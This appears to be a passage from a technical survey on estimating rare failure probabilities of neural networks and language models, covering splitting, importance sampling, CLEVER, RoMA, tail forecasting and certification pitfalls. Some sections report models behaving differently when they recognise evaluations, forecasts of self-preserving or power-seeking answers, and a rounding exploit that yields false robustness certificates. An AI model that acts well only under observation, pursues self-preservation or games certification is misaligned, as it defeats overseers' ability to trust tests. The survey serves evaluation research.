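This guarantee limits overestimation by giving a lower bound on p, equal to δ times the estimate. A program that always reported zero would meet the guarantee, so the guarantee can't support a claim that a network is safe. The proof assumes that the estimated fraction at each level is, on average, no higher than the true one. In the constructed example, about 1% of runs return a hundred times the true value, which is roughly the most that the guarantee allows at δ = 0.01.

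In tests on 100 MNIST images, SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of an ordinary version of subset simulation, which overestimated the average violation rate by more than a factor of two. But the true average was about 0.4%, and at that rate plain sampling needs only about 25,000 draws for a relative error of 10%.

To get reference values for the language-model tests, Wang and colleagues measured how often automated attackers succeeded and multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, as low as 0.1%. The estimates were within 2.6% of these values on average, though the values themselves were uncertain by about 28%. The events were rare mainly because so few users were assumed to be attackers, who succeeded 5% to 25% of the time.

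### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* also reaches rare violations, by drawing inputs from a different distribution, q, that produces them more often. To correct for the change, it gives each violation the weight D(x)/q(x), where D(x) and q(x) are the two densities, and gives every other input a weight of zero. A violation whose density is a hundred times higher under q therefore counts as a hundredth of a violation. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p as long as q can produce every violation that D can.

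The estimate can still be far too low without any sign of trouble. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a standard normal input with violations in both tails. Suppose the violations are the values above 5 and below −4, so p is about 0.000032. A tester who knows only about the upper tail draws 10,000 inputs from a normal distribution centred on 5.

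Each draw has about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of falling below −4, so the sample almost certainly contains only violations from the upper tail. The estimate is about 0.00000029, more than a hundred times too low. The weights vary little, and the reported standard error is only about 2.4% of the estimate. The estimator is still unbiased, because an extremely unlikely draw from the lower tail would have a weight above 10¹⁴.

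The usual remedy is to find the most probable violation in each part of the violating set and draw from a mixture of distributions centred on these *dominating points*. In the example, drawing equally from normal distributions centred on the dominating points, 5 and −4, would estimate p with a relative standard error of about 3% from the same 10,000 draws.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find all the dominating points for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. The method translates the network into an optimisation problem with continuous and whole-number variables and solves it for the most probable violation. It then excludes the half-space that this point covers and repeats the search until no violations remain. The method needs the network's weights, and each search can take a lot of computation on a large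 network. The paper proves that the relative variance grows slowly as violations become rarer, but the theorem doesn't give a value of δ for a particular sample size.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) aims to handle several failure regions without a complete list of them, by combining importance sampling with a series of intermediate levels. As with splitting, the quality of the estimate depends on whether the samples reach those regions.

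### Conservative bounds

For certification, an upper bound on p is more useful than a best guess. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews ways to obtain one when each test takes a lot of computation and the tester relies on a simpler model of the system. Bousquet argues that certification authorities are likely to need more than a proof that an estimate converges as the sample grows, because testers can't tell when a sample is large enough. A useful bound should also have the same order of magnitude as p.

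Deep-PrAE, a method by Arief and colleagues, estimates an upper bound on the probability of a violation by sampling from a set that contains every violation. It assumes that increasing any of the inputs can't turn a violation into a safe case, so if an input is safe, every input with equal or smaller values is safe too. The method trains a classifier to mark dangerous inputs and adjusts it until every input it marks as safe has values no larger than those of some tested safe input. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the inputs marked as dangerous. A poor classifier makes this probability larger than necessary, but if the assumption holds, it doesn't mark any violations as safe.

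The assumption can suit physical systems in which more extreme conditions are always more dangerous. It doesn't suit image classifiers, because brightening every pixel of a misclassified image may restore the correct label. Bousquet notes that such geometric conditions are hard to check.

Importance sampling can also have finite-sample bounds. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a paper on control systems, extends the empirical Bernstein bound to weighted samples. Such bounds usually need a limit on the weights. If a tester takes a tenth of the draws from D itself, no weight exceeds 10.

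This protects against a missed region but gives up much of the saving. Suppose no weight can exceed B. Each draw from q is then a violation with probability at least p/B, so n draws without a violation show at confidence 1 − δ that p is below about B·ln(1/δ)/n. To beat plain sampling, B must be below 1. The weights can't all be below 1 across the whole region, because both densities have a total probability of 1. They can be below 1 on part of it, which is enough if the tester has proved that the rest contains no violations.

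A deterministic verifier can supply that proof. If branch and bound shows that 99.9% of the probability lies in safe boxes, the tester needs to sample only from the remaining 0.1%. If 4,603 draws there produce no violations, the tester can claim with 99% confidence that p is below one in a million. Plain sampling would need about 4.6 million draws without a violation for the same claim. The saving doesn't depend on Markov chains or the shape of the scores, but the network must be small enough for the verifier to handle.

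## Estimates that fit a curve to observed scores

Splitting and importance sampling estimate the probability of rare violations by moving samples towards them. Other methods use only ordinary samples. They record a continuous score for each sample, fit a standard probability curve to the scores, and use the curve to estimate the probability of scores more extreme than any observed. A thousand samples can then produce a probability estimate of one in a billion. The estimate is right only if scores beyond the largest observed one also follow the curve, and there are no data in that range to check this.

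### How CLEVER estimates a safe radius

An attack that changes a network's answer gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that can change it, because a better attack might need a smaller one. A security claim requires a lower bound. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates this bound without running an attack.

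CLEVER starts from a valid theorem. Let g(x) be the network's score for the current label minus its score for another label, j. If g is 6 at the original input x₀ and can't fall by more than 3 per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the input at least 2 units to reach label j. In general, no perturbation smaller than

min(g(x₀)/L, R)

can change the label to j, where L is the steepest slope of g (its largest gradient norm) within distance R of x₀. Mathematicians call L the *local Lipschitz constant*. Computing it exactly is impractical for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it from samples:

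1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R = 5 of the input, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a *reverse Weibull distribution* to the maxima. Extreme value theory allows only three families of limiting distributions for the largest value in a growing sample, and this family has a finite upper end.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted curve as L, and compute the score from the formula above.

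To cover attacks towards any label, CLEVER takes the lowest score over all the other labels.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a sample departs from a given curve. The reverse Weibull curve passed for close to 100% of images. But the test compares the curve only with the 500 observed maxima, so it can't check the curve's upper end, which lies beyond all of them.

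The paper also compares the scores with the distances at which attacks succeeded. If an attack succeeds at a distance below the score, the score is not a lower bound. On ImageNet, with the least likely label as the target, this happened for 4% of images on two networks and for 25% on Inception-v3. The paper describes the differences on Inception-v3 as fairly small.

The averages show a larger error on a small CIFAR-10 network. When the target was the second most likely label, the average score was 0.599, but the attack needed an average distance of 0.262 on the same images. A score below the attack's distance may also be too high, because a better attack might succeed at a distance below the score.

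### Why an estimated lower bound is not a lower bound

A sampled slope can't be steeper than the true maximum L, so the largest slope in the sample is usually smaller than L. Dividing by it makes the radius too large, which is unsafe. The fitted curve is supposed to correct this by extending beyond the sample, but nothing guarantees that it extends far enough.

The shortfall can be large even for a smooth function. Suppose an image has 3,072 input values, as in CIFAR-10, and g(x₀) is 5. The function g changes along only one direction, and its downward slope at distance u along it is 1 + u/5. The steepest slope within R = 5 is 2, so the theorem gives a valid lower bound of 2.5. The label changes at a distance of 3.66, where u + u²/10 = 5.

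In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, almost all random points are close to the middle along any one direction. The steepest of CLEVER's 512,000 sampled slopes would therefore be about 1.09, and the fitted upper end would usually be about 1.12. This gives a score of about 4.5, well beyond the point where the label changes.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) summarised the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His main example uses *gradient masking*, which makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network more robust.

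Rounding each input value to the nearest of 255 levels per unit before it enters an ordinary, vulnerable network barely changes the network's answers. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point. CLEVER therefore gives the network a very high score, as it would a constant function.

The theorem requires a function with a limited slope, which a staircase lacks because it has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, which satisfies the requirement. Narrower ramps make it less likely that any sample lands on one. For example, if the ramps cover 10⁻¹³ of each input's range, all 512,000 samples of an ImageNet image with 150,528 input values would miss them in more than 99% of runs.

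Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round every number, so even a smooth function changes in small jumps when computed. Some neurons can saturate, with outputs so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The user gets no warning of this and can't tell a robust network from a failed estimate.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its inputs. A designer can apply the staircase when computing the network's output but ignore it when computing gradients. On an ImageNet network with a staircase that kept three bits per colour, this gave an average score of 0.102 for the second most likely label, compared with 0.142 without the staircase, so the masking did not raise the score. They also noted that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which avoids saturation in the final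 layer.

This answers the objection for masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knew of the staircase could remove it. The reply gives no way to detect unknown masking or saturation inside the network, and it does not bound the error in L. The paper's new version of the score, which uses second derivatives, also estimates a maximum from samples and has the same limitation.

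### RoMA: extrapolating from a normal distribution

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate a violation probability instead of a safe radius. They count a perturbed image as a violation only if the network gives a wrong label with high confidence, for example above 60%. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw random perturbations of an image, typically 1,000, and record the network's highest confidence in any wrong label for each.
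2. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test.
3. If they don't, apply a *Box–Cox transformation*, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make them look more normal, and test again. If the test still fails, report a failure.
4. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and use the normal curve to find the probability of exceeding the threshold.

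If the scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.60 is six standard deviations above the mean. Under the normal curve, the probability of exceeding it is about one in a billion.

Passing the Anderson–Darling test means only that the sample shows no clear departure from normality, which is weaker than Levy and Katz's claim that the test "guarantees the soundness" of the result. The test's 15% significance level limits how often it rejects normal scores, but it doesn't limit how often it accepts scores that aren't normal.

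A mixture of two distributions shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose 99.99% of perturbations produce scores from the normal distribution above, and the other 0.01% produce a score of 0.9. The true violation probability is about one in 10,000. In about 90% of runs, none of the 1,000 perturbations comes from the second group, so the whole sample comes from the normal distribution and usually passes the normality test. RoMA's estimate is then near one in a billion, about 100,000 times too low.

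At 99% confidence, the zero-violation rule would support only a bound of 0.46% from the same 1,000 samples. The difference between 0.46% and one in a billion comes entirely from the assumption that the scores are normal. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be exactly normal, although the transformation may bring them close enough for common events.

### How RoMA has been validated

Levy and Katz tested RoMA on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result for 82% to 90% of queries, depending on the experiment. If the failures tend to occur on less robust images, the reported averages are too favourable.

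As expected, estimated robustness fell with larger perturbations and rose with more training. Average violation rates ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. The paper doesn't compare any of these estimates with a known answer, although its samples would have allowed this. Each category had about a million perturbed images, so at the reported rates there should have been thousands of violations to count.

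*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) later compared RoMA's robustness scores with those from an exact method. On networks for which the exact method finished within 24 hours, RoMA's scores were within 1% of the exact ones. This supports using RoMA for common violations. But a network that fails on 0.9% of inputs has a robustness score of 99.1%, so an estimate of one failure in a billion inputs would also be within 1% of the exact score.

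In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) combined results from many images into one score for each category and claimed a small, bounded statistical error. A bound on the error from sampling images doesn't cover errors in each image's score. If the normal curve understates the tail in the same way for every image, averaging over more images doesn't correct the error.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes RoMA as part of a certification framework for AI regulation and compares it with aviation practice. Levy and Katz cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for the most serious aircraft failures. The published comparison of RoMA with exact results does not cover probabilities that low.

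### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

Language models create a similar problem because companies test them on thousands of queries and then deploy them on billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. They use the *elicitation probability* of each query, the probability that the model shows a given behaviour in response to it. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of 0.001.

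Their method converts each elicitation probability p into the score −ln(−ln p). It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fits a straight line to these points. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer queries. Extreme value theory predicts a straight line if the scores have a tail like that of a *Gumbel distribution*, another of the three limiting families.

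For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so it is multiplied by two thirds. If the same happens with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the top query in 10,000 would have an elicitation probability of about 0.05, and the top query in 100,000 would have about 0.13.

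The forecasts can also estimate the probability that a behaviour occurs at least once, which can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, at least one harmful answer is almost certain.

In the main experiment, another model wrote queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The table compares their method with fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

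| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Probability of at least one occurrence (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Fitting the tail separately worked better than fitting a curve to all the data, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The tail fit's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

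Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but usually very small. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and checked them for keywords that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

Another test involved forecasting whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average forecast error was 0.06. It rose to 0.19 when no prompt in the test sample had made such an answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

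The method can't account for a kind of query that is missing from the test. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of including no such query, while a deployment with 90,000 queries has a 99% chance of including at least one. If the test misses the trick, its ten highest scores contain no information about it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the choice of test queries and don't cover changes in how people use the model, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work.

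### Estimating the probability of a rare word

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem where they could measure the answer. They fed random text to three small language models and estimated how often each would rank a particular *token* (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They used 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples to measure the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

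Two of the methods extrapolate. *Gaussian Logit Difference* fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, much as RoMA does. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) splits the model's final internal activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then combines the first part of each sample with the second part of every other sample, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Combining them this way is valid if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

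The other two methods, which use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token, were the most accurate, followed by QLD. In this direct test of normal extrapolation for rare events, the normal curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate, even though Wu and Hilton had tuned its parameters on tokens with known probabilities.

Many estimates were zero, for which the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. They tested the formula on tokens left out of the fit, but a tester with a new model would have no known probabilities to fit it to. The known probabilities are also rough for the rarest tokens, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

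*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in 2026, repeated the comparison without this adjustment and added its own splitting method. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens. Splitting was more accurate on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and QLD was better when underestimates counted much more.

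The splitting method also depends on an assumed curve, because it draws activations from a fitted distribution. During tuning, the median loss was about five times as large with a normal distribution as with a heavier-tailed one. Some severe underestimates remained, which the paper attributes to a poor fit in the tails.

### What tests on held-out cases establish

A *held-out case* is one the researchers did not use to fit the method. Testing on such cases shows how large the errors were for the models, behaviours and query distributions tested. If future cases resembled a random sample from the same population, the results would also indicate how often to expect large errors. They wouldn't give a δ for one forecast, and a new model is not a random draw from the models already tested. Jones and colleagues' main experiment used four models from one developer, and many of its forecasts shared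 the same queries.

The split between evaluation and held-out data also matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query with importance sampling, then forecasts the highest risk among unseen queries. Its data consist of 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each, and a random split puts 30% of these 7,725 queries in the evaluation set. If the split treats each wording separately, almost every request has at least one wording in the evaluation set, so the reported accuracy applies to new wordings of familiar requests. The forecast also covers a set only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

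Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts over increases of up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, and suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be an increase of six orders of magnitude. A line that fits the first three may not fit the next three, and checking this would require the large test that the forecast is meant to replace.

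*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make forecasts from the fitted line more reliable by changing the AI system. Training repeatedly divides tasks into a small set for making a forecast and a larger set that stands in for deployment, so that the agent's failures on the small set become better predictors of its failures on the larger one. This may reduce forecast errors on similar tasks, but it does not bound the error when the tasks differ.

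### When such estimates are useful

A thousand tests without a failure can't distinguish a model that fails once in 100,000 queries from one that never fails, but elicitation probabilities can if the first model's failures become gradually more likely across the test queries. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour too rare to appear during development is likely to become prominent in deployment because people use these models so much. A developer who waits for a rigorous bound may have no information about such behaviour before release.

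Extrapolation can also work when searching for failures is infeasible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a sensible probability estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. In other settings, a search might succeed but be dangerous. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures during testing, which is a problem if the failures do real damage.

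These estimates are safer as warnings than as grounds for approval. If a forecast is alarmingly high, a developer can test further or delay release, and a false alarm wastes time and money. If the forecast is low, the fitted curve may have missed the failures. Weng and colleagues suggest a similar use for CLEVER, since a score far below the distance at which known attacks succeed may mean that a stronger attack exists.

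Estimates can also help developers decide where to test. To find harmful queries, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a model that takes little compute to run and one that takes more. This method led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it led to the better one 79% of the time. A wrong choice wastes some computation but doesn't lead anyone to certify an unsafe model. During deployment, developers can also compare forecasts with new data and refit the curve as rarer queries arrive.

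## The assumptions behind a stated confidence and how they fail

A stated confidence of 99% holds only under the assumptions of its proof. If an assumption fails, a wrong claim may be far more likely than 1%, and the output usually looks the same. The table lists what each method needs. D is the input distribution, and "exact arithmetic" means the proof ignores rounding.

| Method | Input distribution | Draws | Stopping | Other assumptions |
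|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-violation, Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds | Sampler for D | Independent | Sample size fixed beforehand | None |
| Wald's test, PROVERO | Sampler for D | Independent | Rule fixed beforehand | None |
| Confidence sequences | Sampler for D | Independent | Any time | None |
| Randomized smoothing | Gaussian noise, set by the certifier | Independent | Depends on the bound used | Exact arithmetic |
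| NPAQ | Uniform over bit strings | Independent parity constraints | Set by the program | Exact arithmetic |
| Branch and bound | Known probability for every box | None needed | Any time | Exact arithmetic |
| Tolerance limits, scenario optimisation | Sampler for D | Independent | Sample size fixed beforehand | Convex problem (scenario optimisation) |
| PT-LiRPA, claim about all inputs | Sampler for the region | Independent | Sample size fixed beforehand | Tail shape, exact arithmetic |
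| ProxC | Calibration images that represent future images | Independent | Sample size fixed beforehand | Exact arithmetic |
| Last Particle | Sampler for D | Independent starting points | Step limit fixed beforehand | Ideal replacements |
| Multilevel splitting (no δ) | Sampler for D | Independent starting points | Level reaches zero or estimate falls below P_min | Ideal refreshes |
| Importance sampling | Known density | Independent | Sample size fixed beforehand | Limited weights, for a proven δ |
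| CLEVER, RoMA, Gumbel forecasts (no δ) | Sampler for D | Independent | Sample size fixed beforehand | Tail shape |

Repeated checks within a run, imperfect Markov chains and wrong tail shapes can each invalidate a result, as earlier examples showed. The problems below can affect even the simplest tests. Those tests do have the advantage of not needing exact arithmetic. If the tester runs the deployed program on the same kind of hardware as in deployment, the results already include its rounding errors.

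### Attackers don't sample from D

A bound on p limits how often violations occur by chance. Suppose p is one in a million. Baluta and colleagues report an average of 0.003 seconds per sample on their ImageNet networks. At that speed, an attacker who only guesses would find a violation after about 50 minutes on average.

Attackers who use the network's gradients can succeed even when random perturbations almost never do. For example, a linear classifier's label might change at a distance of 1 from an image with 150,528 input values, the usual size for ImageNet. An attacker who uses the gradient to move straight towards the boundary needs a perturbation only slightly longer than 1. A random perturbation of length 10 typically moves the image only about 0.03 towards or away from the boundary, and its chance of changing the label is below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

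Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Their method may also miss counterexamples whose total probability is below P_min, the value at which it stops.

Baluta and colleagues present evidence that the two quantities are related. For each image, they found the largest radius at which PROVERO returned "Yes" with θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, and called it the *adversarial hardness*. They compared this radius with the smallest perturbations found by two standard gradient-based attacks, PGD and C&W. Across 38 networks, with 25 images each, the correlation averaged 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for C&W. Images for which violations were common at small radii therefore tended to be easy to attack.

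The relationship was weaker for larger networks. On the five ImageNet networks, the correlations averaged 0.72 for PGD and 0.65 for C&W. The lowest correlation on any network was 0.39, for C&W on an MNIST network. With 25 images, a correlation of 0.39 has a p-value of about 0.06, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that every p-value was below 0.01. The comparison also excludes cases in which the attacks failed.

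Even a perfect correlation wouldn't make hardness a safe radius. If every image had a linear boundary like the one above, at various distances, violations would reach 0.1% of the ball when its radius was about 126 times the distance an attacker needs. The correlation would be exactly 1, but a user who treated the hardness as a safe radius would overestimate the safe distance by that factor.

Baluta and colleagues suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. However, they calculated each correlation across images within a single network, which doesn't show that hardness ranks different networks correctly. Their paper illustrates how it might not, using two classifiers. One has more violations overall than the other, but its nearest violation is farther away. They caution that hardness is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

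### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

Suppose a tester has shown that the violation rate p is below 0.001 for English prompts, and 2% of users then write in a language the test left out. If the model fails on every prompt in that language, the overall violation rate could be as high as 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02, or about 2.1%. Testing more English prompts would not lower this figure below 2%.

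Let τ be the *total variation distance* between D and the deployment distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The violation rate in deployment is at most p + τ. This bound is useful only if τ is about as small as the violation rate the user will accept, and such a small difference between two distributions of images or text is hard to measure.

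Testing each kind of input separately lets the user recalculate the bound when the mix of inputs changes. If p is below 0.001 for one kind and below 0.01 for another, the overall rate is below 0.15% when the second kind makes up 5% of inputs, and below 0.55% when it makes up half. But this doesn't help with a kind of input that nobody tested, or with changes within each kind.

Language models may also behave differently because they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognise evaluations, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and never misbehaves on those, and suppose recognition is unrelated to how dangerous a prompt is. A violation rate of 1% in deployment would then appear as 0.1% in the test. If *a* is the share of recognised prompts, the tester would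 have to divide the measured bound by 1 − *a* to bound the deployment rate.

The value of *a* is hard to establish. To measure recognition, researchers give a model transcripts of tests and of real use and ask it to tell them apart. Li and colleagues found that the choice of model used to generate the transcripts of real use accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results and could change which models ranked highest. Question wordings that worked well for one model could do little better than chance on another.

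*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes at least one case in which this problem led an outside evaluator to decline to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often mentioned that it might be in a test. The paper also cites work in which researchers altered a model's internal activations to make it behave more as it would in deployment. Such a test may be more realistic, but a sampling bound from it applies only to the altered model.

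Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' spoken awareness of being tested has only a limited effect on their behaviour. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who measured the *compliance gap*, the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it appears to be observed and when it doesn't. Only 5 of 25 models had a gap above 1%.

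This is reassuring for a test that aims to detect a failure rate of 20%, but much less so for a claim that p is below 0.1%, because a gap of 1 percentage point is ten times that limit. Researchers making that claim would need to show that the gap is well below 0.1 points, which takes far more samples than showing that it is below 1 point. These findings also come from tests in English.

### Many certificates at once

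Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at δ = 0.001. If the errors are independent and each occurs with the full permitted probability, the chance of at least one false certificate is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%.

The union bound gives a limit of 50% whether or not the errors are independent.

Someone who needs all 500 certificates to be correct should divide δ by 500. When all 100,000 noisy copies agree and σ = 0.5, this lowers the certified radius from 1.91 to 1.82. Keeping the original radius would take 1.9 times as many copies.

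Someone who needs only the share of certified images can allow for a few false certificates. If errors are independent, the probability of more than three among 500 images is below 0.2%. Three would lower a certified accuracy of 49% (245 images) to 48.4%. Cohen and colleagues call their published figures "approximate" because some certificates may be false. They describe a conversion to figures that hold with high probability but omit it from the main results because the difference is negligible when δ is small. The calculation above is consistent with this if errors are independent.

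### Repeating a test until it passes

A supplier can also repeat a test on one network and report only the run that passed. If the network is exactly at the threshold and δ = 0.01, the chance of at least one pass in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

With θ = 0.001, each try plans for 4,603 draws but stops at the first violation, so it uses about 990 on average. A hundred tries therefore take about 99,000 draws, or only five minutes at 0.003 seconds per draw. Retrying works best when p is near the threshold. If p is 0.002, a single try passes with a probability of only about 0.01%, and at least one of 100 tries passes about 1% of the time.

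Searching for a favourable random seed has the same effect as repeating the test. So does testing many slightly different versions of a network and submitting whichever one passes. An auditor can prevent the seed search by choosing the seed after the supplier has submitted the final network.

Splitting δ works here as it does for planned checks. Each try can use δ/K if the parties agree on at most K tries, and the k-th try can use δ/(k(k + 1)) if they set no limit. With no limit, δ = 0.01 and θ = 0.001, the tenth try would need about 9,300 clean draws instead of 4,603. A tester can also pool the draws from all tries in one confidence sequence. In the example above, the pooled data would contain about 99 violations in 99,000 draws, which leaves little doubt that the network is close to the threshold.

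A more serious error is to repair a network using the inputs on which it failed and then test it again on the same sample. The repaired network may give the right answer on all 4,603 inputs in the sample, whatever its violation rate on other inputs. The draws are no longer independent of the network, so no adjustment of δ is enough, and each repaired network needs to be tested on newly drawn inputs.

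### Rounding errors in smoothing certificates

The smoothing theorem treats pixel values and noise as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds their sum. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that this rounding can produce false certificates.

The theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of similar images. After rounding, the last digits of a noisy pixel can retain traces of the original value. Voráček and Hein found that when two CIFAR-10 images differ by at most two brightness levels in each value, a noisy copy of one can have only about a 2 × 10⁻⁷ chance of also being a possible copy of the other. A sample of 100,000 copies would then contain such a copy only about 2% of the time. Without further assumptions about the network, the votes at the first image give almost no information about the second.

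To show the effect, they built a simple classifier that responds to these traces. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around one input, although the smoothed classifier gave a different label at a distance of about 0.8. They then extended the construction to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, divided into two classes. The procedure could certify every image at a radius of 3, but each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test images could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network and obtain false certificates without changing the network's behavior on other images.

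The repair rounds each noisy pixel to a whole brightness level before the image enters the network. The program draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, instead of adding noise to the image and rounding the sum. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that any value is drawn incorrectly is below 0.0004%, and the program can detect the doubtful cases and count them against the certificate. In the simple example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is valid.

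On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the repair hardly changed the results. With σ = 0.5, the standard and repaired procedures both certified 50.2% of 500 images at radius 0.5. This suggests that rounding errors seldom matter unless someone designs a network to exploit them. But as Voráček and Hein point out, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the standard procedure is sound.

Drawing new noise for each image with the repaired procedure raised the time per image from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 8.7 to 129 seconds on ImageNet. Voráček and Hein therefore draw one set of noise and reuse it for all images, which removes nearly all of the extra time. Each certificate's probability of error is still at most δ, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise could produce many false certificates at once.

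Reusing the same noise across images requires a larger correction for many certificates, because their errors may no longer be independent. With 500 images and δ = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is still at most 0.5. Without independence, this guarantees only that the chance of 50 or more false certificates is at most 1%. A certified accuracy of 49% would then support a true figure of only about 39% at 99% confidence. The actual error is probably much smaller, but proving this would require new noise for each image or a smaller δ.

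Not all current work includes the repair for attacks on floating-point arithmetic. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* states the numerical limits of its results and does not claim that they hold against these attacks.

### Rounding errors in the deployed network

A certifier that computes exactly can still give a false guarantee if the deployed network rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied a deterministic certifier that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof. The certifier bounds how quickly the network's scores can change and certifies an image if the gap between the top two scores is large enough. Because its bounds are cautious, they might have left enough room for rounding errors.

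Murray found false certificates on all three image networks he tested, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none. He then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors while leaving the certifier's calculations essentially unchanged. The altered MNIST network had an accuracy of 98.33%, down from 98.40%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and the search showed at least 24 of these certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

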